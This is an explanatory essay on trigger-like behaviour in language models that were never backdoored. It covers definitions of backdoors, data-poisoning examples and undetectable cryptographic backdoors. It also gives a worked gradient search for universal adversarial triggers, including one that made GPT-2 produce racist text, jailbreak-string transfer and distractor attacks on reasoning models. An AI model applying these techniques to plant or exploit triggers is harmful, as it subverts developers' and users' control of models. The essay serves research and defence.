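# Trigger-like behaviour in language models that were never backdoored

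## What a backdoor is, and what a trigger is in a clean model

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone deliberately puts into a machine-learning model and that a particular input feature, the trigger, switches on. On ordinary inputs the model works as its owner expects, so routine testing may never reveal the backdoor. Researchers call a model clean if nobody has planted anything in it, but a clean model can have triggers too. Ordinary training on ordinary data sometimes leaves it with a word, phrase or image patch that switches its output just as consistently.

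*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares a planted backdoor with a trigger in a clean model, using models that label film reviews as positive or negative. One model had a backdoor triggered by a six-word phrase. When the phrase was added to a review that called a Harry Potter film a favourite, the model labelled the review negative. Another model was trained only on clean data, yet adding the single word "tomatoes" flipped its labels for 90% of the test reviews.

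### Models, tokens and poisoning

Both of these models are text classifiers, which read a passage and return one label from a fixed list. A generative language model, the kind behind a chatbot, writes new text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and a program called a tokenizer splits all text into them before a model processes it. What looks like one word may be several tokens. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, gives the example of "CalatheaOrnata", a planted trigger that the tokenizer of Meta's LLaMA 2 splits into seven tokens. For each token, a model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training, and does all its further computation on those numbers.

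The usual way to plant a trigger is data poisoning, in which an attacker alters part of the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) drew a small red square on 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and relabelled those images as class 0. A model trained on this data assigns class 0 to other images when someone adds the square. An attacker can poison a review classifier in the same way, using a phrase instead of the square. In a generative model, the planted behaviour can be a whole way of answering. Reese and colleagues trained language models that, when the trigger appeared, answered the user's question correctly and then shifted into an advertisement for a fictional product.

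Researchers measure a trigger by its attack success rate, the share of inputs for which adding the trigger changes the output to the target. With a classifier, they can count these cases directly. With a generative model, they must first decide which replies count as the target behaviour, so success rates for the two kinds of model are hard to compare.

### Four properties of a backdoor vulnerability

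Tao and colleagues wanted one definition to cover both planted and natural triggers. They write f for the model and g for the trigger, a function that takes an input x and returns it with a change, such as an inserted word. A loss L measures how far the model's answer is from a given label. Their definition combines four properties.

- Functionality: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs. The average of L(f(x), y), where y is the correct label, stays below a small threshold.
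- Exploitability: with the trigger added, the model gives the label that the attacker wants. The average of L(f(g(x)), yₜ), where yₜ is the target label, is also small.
- Uniformity: the same g has this effect on most inputs of the class under attack. A universal trigger works on inputs of every class.
- Stability of human perception: a person would give the input the same label with the trigger as without it.

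Tao and colleagues say a model has a backdoor vulnerability if someone can find a g for which all four properties hold. The first property rules out broken models, such as a classifier that calls every review negative and so would seem to respond to any word. The fourth rules out changes that alter the right answer. For example, adding "I take it all back, the film is dreadful" to a favourable review will probably change the label, and it should. A trigger can still be obvious. A reader will notice a stray "tomatoes" at the end of a review but will not take it as a change of opinion.

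No formula exists for what a person would perceive, so Tao and colleagues also give a working version of the definition, which replaces the human judge with a limit on the distance between the original input and the altered one. The distance is the number of changed pixels for an image patch, and the number of changed words or tokens for a trigger made of words. This substitute is weaker for text than for images, because inserting the single word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a patch that covers 1% of a photograph seldom changes what the photograph shows. A person therefore needs to check a short trigger in a text classifier before anyone can say that it meets the fourth property.

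A trigger differs from most adversarial examples because the same trigger works across many inputs. In its glossary of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. An attacker usually makes one for a single input. Swapping two adjectives may flip the label of one review but not the next, so the attacker has to search again each time. Once an attacker finds a trigger, they can add the same word to other reviews, including ones written after the search.

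A universal adversarial perturbation falls between the two. It is a single pattern of faint noise that makes an image model misclassify pictures of many classes. Tao and colleagues consider it related to the natural backdoor but different in two ways. It has no particular target label, and it must be too faint to notice, which excludes visible patches and inserted objects.

The definition requires the same function g for every input, but g can add something different to each one. For an untampered image classifier, Tao and colleagues found a function that puts a different patch in a different place on each picture and makes the classifier label every cat in their sample as a bird. But a procedure that computes a new adversarial example for each input is also a function from inputs to inputs, so without some limit on g, the definition would not distinguish triggers from adversarial examples.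 Tao and colleagues limit g in practice by searching only among functions built on a few templates. This problem does not arise with a fixed word or phrase, because g inserts the same tokens into every input.

### Origin or behaviour

Tao and colleagues call what they found "natural backdoors" and defend the name by analogy with software. Malicious developers create some security holes and many more are honest mistakes, but an intruder can use either. So their definition leaves out how the trigger arose.

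Reese and colleagues object to this terminology. In their chapter on image models and other conventional networks, they choose "natural vulnerabilities" over "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that someone intended to manipulate the model, and brittleness is not evidence of that intent. However, their executive summary and their chapter on large language models both use "natural trojans". They also point out that other researchers have used "natural trigger" for a phrase that an attacker plants on purpose and that reads naturally in its sentence.

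Disagreements about the term "backdoor" arise because some definitions go by origin and others by behaviour. NIST's glossary goes by origin. It defines data poisoning as the work of an adversary who controls part of the training data, a backdoor pattern as something that triggers adversary-specified behaviour, and a trojan as a malicious modification. Older work on software also tends to define backdoors by origin. Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, define a backdoor as an intentional construct that a system's implementer knows about, that its users do not, and that compromises the security they believe they have. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, observes that computing has never agreed on a definition and proposes that a mechanism must meet three criteria to count as a backdoor, namely intent, consent and access.

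Whether a trigger was planted matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a supplier. A planted trigger casts suspicion on the rest of the model and on the supplier's other models. A natural trigger is a defect, and the buyer may reasonably ask the same supplier to repair it. But a tester who has only the finished model can observe only its behaviour, which may not show whether a trigger was planted. Reese and colleagues faced this problem when defining what their detection teams should look for. They describe a trojan as something that makes a network behave in a specific way when a specific trigger is present, but concede that a network which consistently gets one category wrong may be trojaned or may just be badly trained. Adversarial examples make the distinction harder, since a patch optimised against a finished model can act much like a patch trained into it. The organisers therefore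 trained their competition models to be as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could, so that planted triggers would stand out.

Khaddaj and colleagues ran two experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the first, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures and left every label unchanged. The trained model was then more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. In the second, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model answer "tennis ball". Suppose the hats had instead been in the original photographs because many owners photograph their cats in hats. The training set and the resulting model could be identical to those in the first experiment. The two models would then behave the same way, but if a backdoor is defined by its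 origin, only the model trained on the pasted hats has one.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude from examples like these that, without further assumptions, the line between a planted trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. They add the assumption that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data, roughly the one for which each extra example changes the model most. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and there would be no reason for a defence to single out the weaker of the two. That is a sensible policy for cleaning a dataset, but it concerns how features affect the model's behaviour. Whether somebody pasted the hats in is a separate question of fact, which a record of how the dataset was assembled could settle even if no study of the pictures can.

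The opposite case is a planted backdoor that a tester cannot feasibly find from the model's behaviour, which cryptography makes possible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how a dishonest trainer can build a classifier together with a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can change the output for any input by altering the input slightly. For everyone else, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. This result assumes that the tester can only query the model. For certain simple training methods, they prove a stronger result, in which even a tester who reads all the model's weights and training data cannot detect the backdoor. These are theoretical constructions for classifiers, but they show why the words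 "can be found" matter in a behavioural definition: the trigger function exists, but only the holder of the key can compute it. A natural trigger has no key, so anyone with the model and enough computing power can search for it, and the developer has no head start.

The two criteria can have separate terms, with "backdoor" referring to origin and "trigger" to behaviour. A clean model then has no backdoor by definition, but it can have triggers, which are called "planted" or "natural" according to their origin. These terms separate what a tester observed from what somebody did, though some cases don't fit the scheme well.

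### Hard cases

Many chat models have a switch that their developers deliberately trained into them. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two short flags that a user can type, one to make the model reason at length before answering and one to make it answer immediately. The developers fine-tuned the model on conversations containing these flags and trained it to follow the last one when there were several. Software can also make the model answer immediately without a flag, by starting its reply with an empty reasoning block. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that training taught the models to respond directly after such a block. Other models have similar switches. According to *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), the chat template of GLM-4.6V-Flash, the program that formats conversations for the model, appends a no-thinking flag to the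 user's messages.

Here the Qwen developers deliberately trained a fixed string to change the model's behaviour on almost any input. Neither definition counts this as a backdoor when read carefully, though a crude reading of either would. Thomas and Francillon require that users not know of the mechanism, and the Qwen developers published theirs. Tao and colleagues require that the model's answer be wrong and that human judgement stay unchanged. A quick answer is not in itself wrong, and a person who read the flag as an instruction would expect a different reply. The exclusion under Thomas and Francillon's definition is easier to overturn. If the developers had kept a flag secret and trained it to switch off the model's refusals, the same technique would have produced a backdoor in the full sense.

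A second difficulty is that an accident in the training data can look the same as an attack. Suppose a web page repeats an odd phrase next to lavish praise, a crawler collects the page, and a classifier trained on the crawl then rates any text containing the phrase as positive. If nobody intended this, there was no adversary, so on NIST's definitions there was no poisoning and the model counts as clean. If the four properties also hold, the phrase is a natural trigger. Yet an attacker could have written the same page. Thomas and Francillon describe the equivalent in software as a deniable backdoor, a planted flaw that looks like a bug, and conclude that nobody can tell it from an accidental flaw on technical grounds. Any evidence of intent is outside the finished program, for instance in the logs that show who changed the code and when. For the web page, that evidence would come from whoever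 wrote it.

Generative models show a milder version of this effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested the base version of Olmo-3-7B, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions, on 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. The model's replies were started with short openings. An apologetic opening built on the words "I" and "sorry" led the model to refuse requests of both kinds, including a harmless one about stopping a Python process. An opening built on "Okay" moved it towards the more selective refusals of the instruction-following version. Nobody planted either opening as a trigger. The apology is a doubtful fit for the four-property definition, though, because a person who saw a reply begin that way would also expect a refusal.

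A developer may also know about a shortcut and leave it in. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility and has learned to associate soccer fields with schools, because schools in its training data often have one. An adversary could lay out a soccer field on a military base to make the model mistake the base for a school. If the developer notices the association before release and ships the model anyway, the model behaves as it would if the developer had never looked, so a definition based on behaviour classifies it the same way in both cases. Under a definition based on origin, the answer is unclear. Nobody inserted the shortcut, but Thomas and Francillon find intent in the difference between the developer's and the user's understanding of the system, and these differ once the developer discovers the shortcut. Zdziarski's test is also inconclusive,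 because the users have not consented but it is debatable whether the developer's silence amounts to intent.

"Natural trigger" still seems the better description, because leaving a fault in place is a different act from planting one, though the term does not excuse the developer. Intent would be difficult to prove in either case. Thomas and Francillon note that a secret password written into a program's source code reveals its author's intent. A trained network usually contains no comparable evidence, because its weights store accidental and planted shortcuts in the same form.

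The last case is a string that makes the model fail at random, with no fixed target. Glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a model hardly saw in training, can have this effect. Tao and colleagues would not count such a string because their definition requires a target label, but Reese and colleagues would. They define a natural vulnerability as one or more input features that, when altered in a specific manner, change the model's prediction without changing the true class, and they analyse only changes to an arbitrary label. They measure the difference between the model's error rates on inputs of one class when an attribute has one value and when it has another.

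Dropping the target makes the definition very broad. Reese and colleagues applied a version of this measure to a model that classifies satellite photographs, and one of the vulnerabilities they found was the time of day. For military facilities, the error rate on pictures taken between eight and nine o'clock differed sharply from the rate at other hours. That is useful to know, but a time of day is less like a trigger than a phrase that an attacker can paste into any input. A string that reliably makes a model fail is closer to a trigger, because anyone can insert it. It has no target, though, so it has no attack success rate in the usual sense, and researchers have to count failures instead. An attacker could also plant such a string deliberately. It would then be a backdoor by origin, although the definition from Tao and colleagues would exclude it.

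## Universal adversarial triggers: strings found by search

A universal adversarial trigger is a sequence of tokens, found by optimisation, that pushes a model towards a chosen output when added to almost any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) named these sequences in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* and published a method for finding them. They tested it on text classifiers, reading-comprehension models and the generative model GPT-2. All of these models were trained in the ordinary way, so the triggers had not been planted.

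### How the search works

The attacker picks a target label yₜ and searches for a single trigger t that produces it on as many inputs as possible. As before, f is the model and L is the loss. The attacker tries to minimise the average of L(f(t; x), yₜ) over the inputs x, where "t; x" means the trigger followed by the input. This is the exploitability condition from Tao and colleagues' definition, with g limited to inserting the same tokens into every input.

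An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly and see whether the loss falls, but can't change a word slightly, so the method works with the tokens' embeddings. For each number in an embedding, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased. The search has six steps.

1. Choose a length and fill the trigger with dummy tokens, such as "the the the".
2. Add the trigger to a batch of inputs (positive film reviews, say, if the target label is "negative") and run the model on them.
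3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the embedding of each trigger token, averaged over the batch.
4. For one position in the trigger, score every token in the vocabulary by (e′ − e) · ∇L, where e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of the possible replacement, and ∇L is the average gradient. The score estimates how much the loss would change after the swap, so the lowest score is the most promising.
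5. Try the best few candidates in the trigger, measure the actual loss on the batch, and keep the best.
6. Move to the next position, then to a new batch, and repeat until the trigger stops improving.

Two numbers per embedding are enough to work through one replacement, though real embeddings have hundreds. Suppose the current token has the embedding (0, 0) and the average gradient is (1, −2). Increasing the first number then raises the loss, and increasing the second lowers it twice as fast. Three candidates score as follows.

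| Candidate e′ | (e′ − e) · ∇L | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | (−1) × 1 + 1 × (−2) | −3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−2) | 3 |

The second candidate wins. If the loss was 5 before the swap, the estimate is that it will fall to 2.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between one embedding and the next, which is only roughly true. The real loss after the swap might be 4, and the candidate with the second-best score might turn out better. Step 5 checks for this by running the model on the leading candidates. Wallace and colleagues also used beam search, which carries several partial triggers forward from one position to the next instead of just one. This made little difference for classifiers but helped a lot with question answering.

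The averaging in step 3 makes the trigger universal. A token that flips the prediction for one review and does nothing to the others barely moves the average, so the search tends to pick tokens that work across the whole batch. Scoring the vocabulary takes only one short multiplication per token, but the attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient.

### What the first searches found

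For a classifier of film reviews, the search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting those three words in front of positive reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Accuracy fell further as triggers got longer, from 46% with one word to 13% with ten. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion, because putting "amazing" in front of a bad review changes what the review appears to say.

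The largest effects were on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). Adding the single word "championship" to the hypothesis reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 89.94% to 0.55%, averaged over three models. "Nobody" had an even larger effect, and made one of the models label 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions.

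"Championship" is nevertheless the more convincing trigger. Under the four-property definition, a person must give the same answer with the trigger as without it, and someone who reads "nobody" in front of "a man is sleeping" might reasonably take it as a clumsy negation. "Championship" is harder to read as anything but a stray word, although a strict reader could argue that it adds something the premise does not support.

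In SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the model answers by copying a phrase from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a violent phrase as the attacker's answer, placed it inside the trigger, and searched for the words to put around it. The model they ran the search on gave the attacker's answer to 31.6% of "why" questions. Their best-known figure, 72%, comes from a second model with a different kind of embedding, after they had deleted some tokens from the trigger and queried that model to see which deletions helped. The phrase alone succeeded on only 0.6% of "why" questions with the first model and 12.9% with the second, so the surrounding words mattered a lot.

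Wallace and colleagues searched for a string that made GPT-2 more likely to produce a set of racist statements. They used a set rather than a single target continuation because a fluent model adapts its text to whatever came before. The search found a nonsensical string of six tokens. They generated 100 texts from it and read them all, and 63 contained an explicitly racist statement.

All of these models are small and old by today's standards. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) repeated the search on DistilBERT, a compact model with the transformer design that modern language models share. A five-token trigger reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, so the newer architecture did not remove the weakness.

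### What the triggers revealed about the training data

A trigger works on many inputs, so it can expose a general habit of the model. To see where the SNLI triggers came from, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label in the data, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The fraction compares how often the word and the label occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of pairs whose hypothesis contains a certain word are contradictions. The fraction is then 0.9 divided by 0.33, or about 2.7, and its logarithm is positive. For a word unrelated to the label, the fraction is 1 and the logarithm is 0.

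"Nobody" had the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the contradiction label of any word in the dataset, and most of the other triggers for contradiction and neutral ranked near the top of the PMI lists for their labels. These correlations are spurious, meaning they hold in the training data but not in the task itself. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on both sentences, so one word in the hypothesis should rarely determine the label.

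The match could have been a coincidence of the search, so a reverse test is stronger evidence. Wallace and colleagues took words with very high PMI for contradiction, without searching for triggers, and added them to entailment pairs. One model's accuracy fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". These triggers could therefore have been found by counting words in the dataset.

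The same account may explain why the search found hardly any words that made models label neutral or contradictory pairs as entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger cannot share words with every premise, so it cannot exploit that tendency.

Word counts explain much less of the SQuAD result. "Because" often comes before the answer to a "why" question, but triggers built from such high-PMI words worked only slightly better than the attacker's phrase alone. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, leaving only "who?", "when?" or "where?", the triggers succeeded every time. The model was selecting a phrase of the right type in the right surroundings, and the rest of the question had sometimes prevented it from choosing the attacker's answer.

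### Why such strings exist

Learned shortcuts are the best-supported explanation, at least for SNLI. They may also account for some triggers that look like nonsense. For example, "comedy comedy blutarsky" made the review classifier classify most negative reviews as positive, and Blutarsky is the surname of a character in a film comedy. The standard training set has only 8,544 review sentences, so a rare name may occur in just a few of them. If those few share a label, no training example contradicts the association between the name and that label.

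Models can also pick up shortcuts earlier, while learning from raw web text before anyone trains them for a particular task. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) searched for triggers on RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and tested them on classifiers that work by filling in a blank in a sentence. One set of three-word triggers flipped the predicted label on 27.4% of film reviews on average, compared with 6.0% for random words. Many of the triggers resembled stray text from web pages, such as "Email Cancel Send", and the study attributes them to unclean training data.

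Ilyas and colleagues offered a different explanation for image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that images contain patterns that mean nothing to people but predict the label, even on new images. Using these patterns helps a model classify images correctly, but it also lets an attacker change the model's answer by altering them. To test this, they altered photographs imperceptibly so that an existing model misclassified them, then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new model trained on it still classified unaltered photographs well above chance, so the invisible patterns must have carried real information about the classes.

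Unlike a shortcut, a pattern that truly predicts the class would survive in a better dataset of the same kind. The word "nobody" predicts contradiction only because of how people wrote the SNLI sentences, so a more careful dataset would break the link. No one has shown, however, that text triggers such as the GPT-2 string rely on truly predictive patterns, and the image experiment does not carry over easily to text, because people can read every word of a text trigger.

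A third explanation is the sheer number of possible strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁸, possible strings of six tokens. If only one in 10²⁰ of these flipped a model's labels, the model would still have about 160 million triggers. Testing every string at a billion per second would take around 500 billion years, so the failure to find a trigger in a model is weak evidence that it has none.

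However, the counting argument does not show that any trigger exists, because the number of possible strings gives no information about what fraction of them work. For example, any of the 1.6 × 10²⁸ strings could be put before a film review, but few if any of the nonsensical ones would change a careful reader's view of whether the reviewer liked the film.

Chance also cannot explain why one string works on so many inputs. Suppose that a random string had a one in ten chance of flipping the model's classification of any given review, independently of the others. It would then have a 10⁻³⁰ chance of flipping all of 30 reviews, and the expected number of such strings in the whole space would be about 0.016. Universal triggers exist because a string's effects on different reviews are not independent. An explanation of these triggers has to account for why the model responds to the string in much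 the same way whatever follows it.

For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues considered 100 candidates at each of the trigger's six positions, or 600 trials per pass. If triggers were as rare as one in 10²⁰ and scattered at random, a search of this size would almost never find one. Either triggers are far more common than that, or the gradient guides the search towards them.

Universal triggers are common on SNLI. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient search with a simpler one that draws words at random and keeps those that reduce accuracy most. The random search found "sisters", which reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.6%. The gradient search found "mars", which reduced it to 0.1%. There are only as many possible one-word triggers as there are words in the vocabulary, so this result does not depend on an astronomical number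 of possible strings. The counting argument is more relevant to long strings, where it mainly explains why finding some string that flips labels is poor evidence of tampering. This is a problem for trigger inversion, which uses the same search to detect backdoors, and for contests such as the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, where entrants had to recover the specific strings the organisers had planted.

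### Triggers that read as ordinary English

A filter for rare words would catch "zoning tapping fiennes", whose words appear on average 14 times in the film-review dataset, compared with 6,700 times for the words of a normal review. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for triggers that are harder to notice. The search uses a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. It adjusts the numbers instead of the words, and keeps them close to their starting values so that the generator still produces fairly fluent English. The researchers ran the search from 256 starting points and selected the phrase with the best balance of damage and fluency.

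Song and colleagues searched for triggers that read like natural text. One of them, "combined energy efficiency", cut a classifier's accuracy on negative film reviews from 82.57% to 19.96% when placed in front of the reviews. These triggers were more fluent than those found by the earlier method of Wallace and colleagues, but less effective. The best eight-word trigger from Song and colleagues reduced accuracy on negative reviews to 8.55%, while the earlier method reached 2.85% at the same length. When people rated texts with triggers attached, they judged the text natural in 44% of ratings for the new triggers and 23% for the earlier ones, compared with 83% for unaltered text.

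These ratings measure only how natural the text sounds, and a meaningful trigger sometimes also changes the correct label. One SNLI trigger, which begins "the man drowned in hospital", reduced accuracy on neutral pairs from 86.52% to 3.26%. But adding a drowning to the hypothesis may make it contradict a premise about a man in a park, in which case the model is right to change its answer. "Combined energy efficiency" does not have this problem, because it has no bearing on whether a film is good.

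Arockiaraj and colleagues have the same difficulty with film reviews. They kept the gradient search but allowed only common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalised phrases that GPT-2 found improbable. The resulting triggers, such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage", reduced accuracy on positive reviews to as little as 4%. Unlike the two earlier teams, they did not exclude opinion words, so a reader who met that phrase at the start of a favourable review would have good reason to hesitate. Adding "bad bad bad" reduced the same classifier's accuracy from 91% to 38%. Their triggers show how easily strong language outweighs the rest of a review, but they do not meet the requirement that a person's judgement stay the same.

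They also tested a defence by repeatedly searching for new triggers and retraining the classifier on reviews that contained them. After 100 rounds, accuracy on negative reviews under attack had risen from 3% to 49%, and accuracy on untouched reviews had not fallen. They take this as a sign that the fault lay in the dataset rather than the model. The result supports that conclusion only partly at best, since the attack still succeeded about half the time. The retraining may also have taught the classifier to give less weight to real praise at the start of a review.

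### Do triggers transfer to other models?

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can search on a similar model and hope that the trigger transfers. In the 2019 experiments it often did. The SNLI search used two models, but its triggers reduced a third model's accuracy on entailment pairs even more. The GPT-2 string was found using the 117-million-parameter version, but it also made the 345-million-parameter version produce explicitly racist text in 58 of 100 samples. The SQuAD triggers transferred less consistently. The one for "who" questions succeeded 48.3% of the time on the original model but 4.2% on one of the others.

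Shared training data explains part of this, because models that learn from the same dataset can pick up the same shortcuts. It cannot explain all of it, because Song and colleagues found that triggers from a classifier trained on one collection of film reviews lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on another by 18 to 34 points. The two collections may well share biases, though, since both consist of film reviews.

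Transfer was less consistent between chat models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) studied strings meant to make such models answer requests they would normally refuse. The strings transferred unreliably among 13 open models, even between two sizes of Llama 2, though the researchers do not claim that transferable strings cannot exist. "Universal" in the name of these triggers therefore means that they work across inputs, and whether one also works across models has to be tested separately.

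Triggers can also transfer between tasks within a single model. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, takes a document and a question and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. Its weights are closed, so outsiders cannot confirm that it was never backdoored. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, searched for triggers using only those probabilities. They made small random edits to a short text, attached each version to ten documents, and kept the versions that raised the average probability of a wrong "no".

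They ran this search on nine collections of documents, each with its own question, such as whether a news story is about sport. The triggers flipped the answer on 114 of 264 documents that the search had not used, or 43%, while a neutral note flipped none. Success ranged from 10% on news stories to 67% on patents. Most of the triggers were questions about whether the negative answer was accurate. None mentioned the subject of the developer's question, so the correct answer stayed the same. The exact wording mattered, since altered versions flipped the answer on at most 4% of the documents overall.

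Liu and colleagues tested each trigger on the other eight collections, where it flipped 18% of the documents on average. One trigger, found on full-length scientific papers with a question about computer science, flipped between 90% and 100% of the documents in five other collections with different questions. It probably exploits how Jev handles questions and answers in general, which would explain why it works across tasks. A word like "nobody" exploits a bias in one dataset, and would have no obvious reason to work on patents.

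### Irrelevant sentences and reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before they answer, which might help them notice and ignore an irrelevant sentence. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a search called CatAttack. One language model proposes additions to a maths problem, a second tries to solve the result, and a third checks the answer. The solver was DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model than the intended target, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. For 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 could solve, the search found an addition that made V3 answer incorrectly. R1 also answered 114 of these altered problems incorrectly.

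Rajeev and colleagues checked the altered problems by hand and judged that only about 60% kept their original meaning. They then picked three sentences that could follow any problem: advice about saving 20% of one's earnings, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

They added each sentence to 225 new problems and compared the error rates with those on the unaltered problems.

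| Sentence added | DeepSeek R1 | Smaller model distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about savings | 1.7 times | 1.94 times |
| Fact about cats | 1.0 times | 1.24 times |
| "Around 175?" | 2.0 times | 1.24 times |
| Any of the three | 3.0 times | 2.83 times |

The sentence about cats had no effect on R1 and a small one on the distilled model. These measurements do not support the claim the paper became known for, that the sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The suggestion of 175 harmed R1 the most, but it is not really irrelevant, because it proposes an answer. In one example, R1 reached a contradiction, went back to the suggestion and answered 175.

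The last row also needs care because it counts a problem as a success if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, which gives the model three chances to fail. R1 got 1.5% of the unaltered problems wrong. If the sentences had no effect and errors were independent, R1 would still get at least one of three attempts wrong about 4.4% of the time, close to the combined rate of 4.5% that Rajeev and colleagues report. The rows for single sentences are a safer guide, and they suggest that the best of these triggers raises the error rate from 1.5% to about 3%. This effect is far weaker than that of a single word that flips nearly every entailment pair in SNLI.

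The sentences also made some answers longer. R1's answer was more than 1.5 times as long as its original answer on 28% of the altered problems, and OpenAI's o1 showed the same increase on 26.4%. Some of this may be ordinary variation, because a reasoning model's answers differ in length even when the question stays the same.

Distractions written for a particular problem do far more damage. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics, with and without a passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The passages lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with them. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that cannot reason. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy in general but did not reduce the harm from the passages.

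Reasoning fared better in *DAGGER* (2026), which added distracting details to school-style maths problems. Ordinary models with step-by-step prompting lost up to 40.7 points, while reasoning models lost between 14 and 20 and used about five times as many tokens. Reasoning models were vulnerable in both studies, but the different tasks may explain why the results disagree. An unnecessary quantity in a word problem is fairly easy to discard on a second look, whereas the passage in Akimitsu's problems can mislead a model about the kind of economic situation it faces before it starts calculating.

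Each of these passages would make little sense attached to a different problem, so they are not universal triggers. They do suggest why general-purpose sentences, such as a remark about cats, are so weak against reasoning models. Those sentences are unrelated to any step of the calculation, whereas a well-chosen distraction resembles the information that the problem requires. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one, on simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Models gave much more attention to the added sentence when they answered incorrectly than when they answered correctly. This is a correlation, so the attention may have caused the errors or only accompanied them.

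## Ordinary words and topics that change a clean model's output

Some triggers are ordinary words that a model relies on too heavily. For example, the word "tomatoes" flipped a clean film-review classifier's output on 90% of test reviews. Tao and colleagues downloaded the classifier from the internet and tested it on two collections, one of 25,000 items and one of 1,066. After studying 56 downloaded models, they concluded that natural triggers come mainly from the dataset's composition and partly from the model's architecture and training procedure.

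Explanations of how this happened with "tomatoes" are inferences. Reviewers may mention the website Rotten Tomatoes when they complain about a film's rating, or joke about throwing tomatoes at the screen. If most of these reviews are negative, training will tend to strengthen the connection between the word and the negative label. The classifier may also have learned to associate "tomatoes" with "rotten" from general text before it was trained on any reviews. Anyone with the training data could check the first explanation by counting how many of the reviews that contain "tomatoes" are negative.

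A correlation in the training data does not by itself explain why the effect is so strong. Suppose that half of the training reviews are negative, and that "tomatoes" occurs in 100 reviews, 80 of them negative. The word is four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones. If the rest of a review makes the odds 99 to 1 that it is positive, adding the word should lower them to about 25 to 1. A classifier that weighted the word correctly would still label the review positive. To flip 90% of reviews, the classifier must give the word far more weight than these counts justify.

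A classifier can put too much weight on a rare word because training rewards only correct labels on the training reviews. The extra weight does little harm on those reviews, as long as the classifier can still recognise the few positive reviews containing the word from the other words in them. It becomes a problem only when somebody adds the word to other reviews.

### Testing the link between a word and a label

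A word and a label can also go together by chance, especially if the word is rare. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a simple test for this:

z = (p − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of examples that contain the word, p is the share of those examples that have the label, and p₀ is the expected share if the word carried no information. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. If a word appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them negative, and the base rate p₀ is 0.5, the denominator is √(0.25/100), or 0.05. The deviation is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so z is 0.3/0.05 = 6. Chance would produce a z this high about once in a billion tries.

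Testing every word in a vocabulary requires a strict threshold. SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, contains about 28,000 different words, so a test at the 1% level would flag about 280 of them even if none were linked to a label. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide 1% by the number of words, which sets the threshold at a z-score of about 5.

The test combines the strength of a link with the number of examples, as three invented words show.

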